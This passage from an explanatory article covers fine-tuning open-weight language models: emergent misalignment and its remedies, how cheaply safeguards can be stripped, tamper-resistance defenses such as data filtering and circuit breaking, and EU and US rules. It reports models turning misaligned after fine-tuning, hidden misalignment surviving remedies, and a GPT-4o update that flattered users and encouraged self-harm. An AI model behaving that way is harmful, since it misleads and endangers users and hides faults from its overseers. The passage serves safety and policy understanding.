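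Stopping early is another option. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by using an earlier version of the adapter that had learned at least 90% of the task. With the medical advice, misalignment appeared too soon for that to work. Stopping early could backfire with harmless data, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw the most harm in the first two passes. The shop can save the adapter several times during training and run the safety test on each version. A lower learning rate is also worth testing. In GPT-4o, training at 3% of the default rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

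A remedy may also hide bad behavior without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites research in which three common remedies reduced misalignment, but certain prompts still triggered some of it. The shop should therefore repeat some test questions in the format and style of its training conversations. It should also rerun the whole test on the exported file, after any merging and quantization.

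## Who can change a released model, and what developers and lawmakers can do

The lamp shop needed 3,000 conversations, a short configuration file and either a gaming card or a couple of dollars' worth of rented GPU time. Someone who wants to change the same model for a harmful purpose needs different conversations but much the same setup. A coding agent can write the configuration file, so the remaining skill is mostly in choosing the data and noticing when a run has gone wrong, and weakening a model's refusals takes little of either.

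Many people already make such changes. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) is based on a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face's public records, with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded links between a model and one derived from it. The links cover fine-tuned models, adapters, merges and quantized copies. One model can have several links, for instance when someone creates it by merging two others, so 3.02 million isn't a count of derived models. Private adapters like the shop's don't appear in public records.

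Most downloads are of original models or close variants. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads on Hugging Face went to models that people had modified in at least two successive rounds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable their safeguards. Even 5,000 would be less than 0.3% of the models in the snapshot, but any number of people can download the same one.

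Fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes more memory than a single gaming card has. A 32 GB card can train a model with up to about 40 billion parameters, according to Unsloth's minimum requirements. At 4 bits, the weights alone take about 60 GB for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 120 GB for Qwen3-235B and 350 GB for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. Training these models costs more and is more complicated to set up, but anyone who can pay for several data-center cards can rent them by the hour. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that stripping the safeguards from the newest model of the Chinese company Zhipu would take a few thousand dollars of computing.

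### What a provider can still control

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can check who the customers are, screen their training data, test the resulting model and monitor its use. Researchers have shown that harmful training data can be disguised to pass screening, but a provider that discovers this can close the account and delete the model. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that defenses applied during or after fine-tuning depend on this central control. When people train on their own machines, only protection already built into the weights can still work.

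A provider can quickly reverse an update to a model it hosts. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not have taken back and that people download more than 3 million times a month.

In the second case, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026 that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. No order could have done that to a model whose weights were already public, whereas a business that depends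 on a hosted model can lose it overnight.

### What people do with open weights

Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which few countries or companies can afford. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February, therefore treats open weights as important for global participation in AI. It mentions that users can adapt open-weight models to minority languages and keep sensitive data on their own devices.

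AI Singapore, a national research program, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on text in languages spoken in Southeast Asia, such as Thai, Tamil and Indonesian, and published the result in its SEA-LION family. That training required a cluster of data-center processors, but a school or a small company can now fine-tune the published model on one consumer GPU. AI Singapore could build its model without Meta judging the market large enough or even knowing about the project.

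Kirkby and O'Neill trained medical-note adapters on Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to fit on an ordinary gaming card. A clinic could train and run a model of that size without sending patients' notes to another company, though it would still have to keep the adapter private.

Independent safety research may be the benefit of open weights that is hardest to get any other way. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Much of the evidence on emergent misalignment also comes from university groups that trained open-weight models and examined their internal computations. OpenAI's researchers could do this with GPT-4o, but nobody outside the company could have checked the same features in that model.

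### No recall, and the argument over release

The same independence makes mistakes permanent because, according to the 2026 safety report, nobody can roll back all the copies of an open-weight model. The report adds that safeguards on these models are easier to remove and that their use is harder to monitor. *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, IISD's summary of the report, says misuse is harder to prevent and trace. The House committees add that people can rename a model and build it into other products, which then carry the original's training with no disclosure of where it came from.

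Some of the harm is already well documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For language models, the clearest warning is about hacking. The House committees cite a September 2026 report by an American developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits by itself, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months before that report.

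People who favor limits on release argue mainly that a release can't be undone. A developer has to judge a model once, before publishing it, while attackers have years to find new ways of modifying it. So a small chance of serious harm counts for more than it would with a hosted model, which the developer can fix after launch.

The usual reply is that the danger comes from a model's abilities, whether or not its weights are open. If a model has little knowledge that would help an attacker, removing its refusals does little harm. Attackers can also get past the safeguards on hosted models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. A release also adds little risk if equally capable open models already exist, which was part of OpenAI's reasoning for releasing gpt-oss.

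This reply works well for the shop's 8-billion-parameter model but much less well for the most capable releases. According to the same update, open-weight models were less than a year behind closed ones, and the Zhipu case suggests a shorter gap in hacking. The argument that similar models are already available also weakens each time a release is the first of its kind.

In July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions", warning that such restrictions would undermine competition and push more users toward Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). A rule that binds only American developers could remove American models from the market and leave the risk in place.

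That argument supports having good American open-weight models, but it doesn't show that any particular model is safe to publish. Several signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Meta has published many of them.

Much of the disagreement is about how capable a model must be before permanent release is too risky, and who decides. Very few models that fit on a gaming card today would plausibly reach such a limit. Small models keep improving, though, so future models that fit on the same cards might.

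### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If fine-tuning easily brings out what a model already knows, a developer can try to keep it from learning the dangerous parts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered training text and some without.

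Their filter had two stages. The first looked for words from a list of terms associated with biological threats, and passed any document that contained fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this stage, which took almost no computation. A small language model, trained partly on examples labeled by experts, then screened the rest and rejected those it classified as risky. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and dropped every document the word list flagged, or 8.4% of the pretraining data.

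The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about the unwanted subjects, but about as well on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant scientific papers. The models withstood up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had. For comparison, the running example uses 375 updates and 3 million tokens. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

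O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this provides. Someone who can run a hundred updates can probably run several thousand more, so computing power is a weak barrier. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The public documents and test questions they used as fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material came from a project that cost over $200,000.

The method has clear limits:

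- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts into its prompt or that it finds with a search tool.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge and not for general tendencies, such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests. A model can pick up those tendencies from almost any text.
- The experiments covered one subject, with multiple-choice and fill-in questions, and models that were weaker than others of their size. Casper and colleagues note that a version of filtering tried on gpt-oss was ineffective.
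- Some knowledge is useful for both attack and defense. A model that has never read about software flaws can't exploit them, but it can't help to fix them either.

The last limit matters most at present because hacking is the field where open-weight models have recently caused the most alarm. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help with Llama 3.1 or any other model already released. A developer may discover only at the end of an expensive training run that the filter missed too much.

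### Training a model to resist changes

Other defenses start from a model that already has harmful knowledge. One simulates later fine-tuning during safety training. The program makes a harmful change to a temporary copy of the model, measures how much the copy's safeguards have weakened, and adjusts the original so that the next such change will weaken them less. Another, called circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its intermediate results when it processes harmful material and leave them unchanged for ordinary text.

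Adding this protection late would let a developer keep the model's full range of knowledge, but so far protection added this way hasn't held up. Hossain and colleagues systematically tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defenses, and found that every model's safeguards could be weakened while its general abilities stayed largely intact. They conclude that current defenses of this kind mostly fail. Defenses often looked better in their inventors' own tests, which used different attacks and measures of success.

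O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking covered a weakness of filtering, since it made models worse at using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. But its effect faded quickly under harmless fine-tuning, and no combination of defenses they tested stopped every attack. Such training delays attackers and makes them work harder, but it would be unwise for a developer to rely on it when publishing a dangerous model.

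A developer can also release a model in stages. It first offers the model as a hosted service or to a limited group, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights only if it finds nothing serious. Casper and colleagues list staged release among the methods that need more research.

### Licenses and hosting platforms

A license can forbid uses that are technically possible with the weights. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 bans a list of harmful uses, and it requires anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version to display "Built with Llama" and to begin the model's name with "Llama". The shop would have to follow these terms if it shared its adapter. The Apache 2.0 license, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, allows almost any use.

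Licenses work best against identifiable businesses with something to lose. The House committees report that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This requirement is enforceable because such users are easy to find. An anonymous person who removes a model's safeguards has already decided to ignore the terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) also found that licenses tend to shift from restrictive to permissive as people build new models on older ones, so some of those people may be granting rights they don't have.

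A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can delete a model, suspend an account or make users request access. This makes a harmful model harder to find, which probably stops some casual users. These measures don't affect copies on other sites or private machines, and an 84 MB adapter is easy to share.

### How the EU treats someone who modifies a model

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which are roughly models that can do a wide range of tasks. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) summarizes the test as whether the modification causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes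 such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

The running example is nowhere near that. LoRA takes about four operations per weight for each token, compared with six for full training, so the total is:

4 × 8 billion parameters × 3 million tokens ≈ 10¹⁷ operations

Gradient checkpointing raises this to about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, with all six operations:

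6 × 8 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is about 2.4 × 10²³. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the law firm Freshfields explains, fixed values replace it:

| Situation | Threshold (operations) | Equivalent number of shop runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original computation known, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 × 10²³ | 2.4 million |
| Unknown, ordinary general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² | 330,000 |
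| Unknown, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33 million |

A fine-tuning run takes about an hour on an RTX 4090, which would need almost 300 years to reach the first threshold. Even full training on another 200 billion tokens would reach only about 4% of that threshold. The European Commission accordingly expects, in its *General FAQ*, that most fine-tuning will fall outside the providers' duties. Anyone who did exceed the threshold would have to document only the modification and its new training data.

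The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

Even below the threshold, the shop has other duties. If it puts the model into a customer chatbot, the Act's rules on AI systems require it to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine. Stricter rules would apply if it used the model to select job applicants. Data protection law covers the customer records in its training set, and consumer and copyright law also apply.

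The threshold sensibly spares small businesses paperwork, but it measures the computation used to modify a model rather than the effect of the change. Weakening a model's refusals takes about as little computation as teaching it a return policy, so the person who does it doesn't become a provider either. The Act has more influence on the original developer. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the model's provider must assess and reduce that risk even if the weights are open. Providers of smaller models under a free and open-source license are exempt from some documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

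### The position in the United States

No US federal law bans open-weight models or requires a license to fine-tune one. An executive order of June 2, 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which developers submit their most advanced models for cybersecurity tests before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites people familiar with the plan who say the framework would exempt open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that open models could be reviewed later if their abilities increase sharply.

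Under the exemption, the government tests only the models that a company can still withdraw. The justification in August was that open models were less capable. The House committees' findings about Zhipu have weakened that argument, although a voluntary American framework wouldn't have covered a Chinese company.

Congress has focused more on where models come from than on who modifies them. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government was relying on procurement limits and domestic competition instead of a general ban. The 12 recommendations in the House committees' November 20 report include an American open-weight program, a list of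 the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley, 2026). On December 2, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to keep open-weight models available, citing lower costs across many industries (*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, Dille, 2026).

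A list of components would help an honest company find out that a product contains a model with a known fault. It would do little against someone who hides a model's origin, and nothing about a private adapter.

Stronger measures face legal as well as practical obstacles. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints but cannot regain control of published weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way. A ban on publishing weights would also leave every existing copy in place, including the 16 GB file on the lamp shop's computer.
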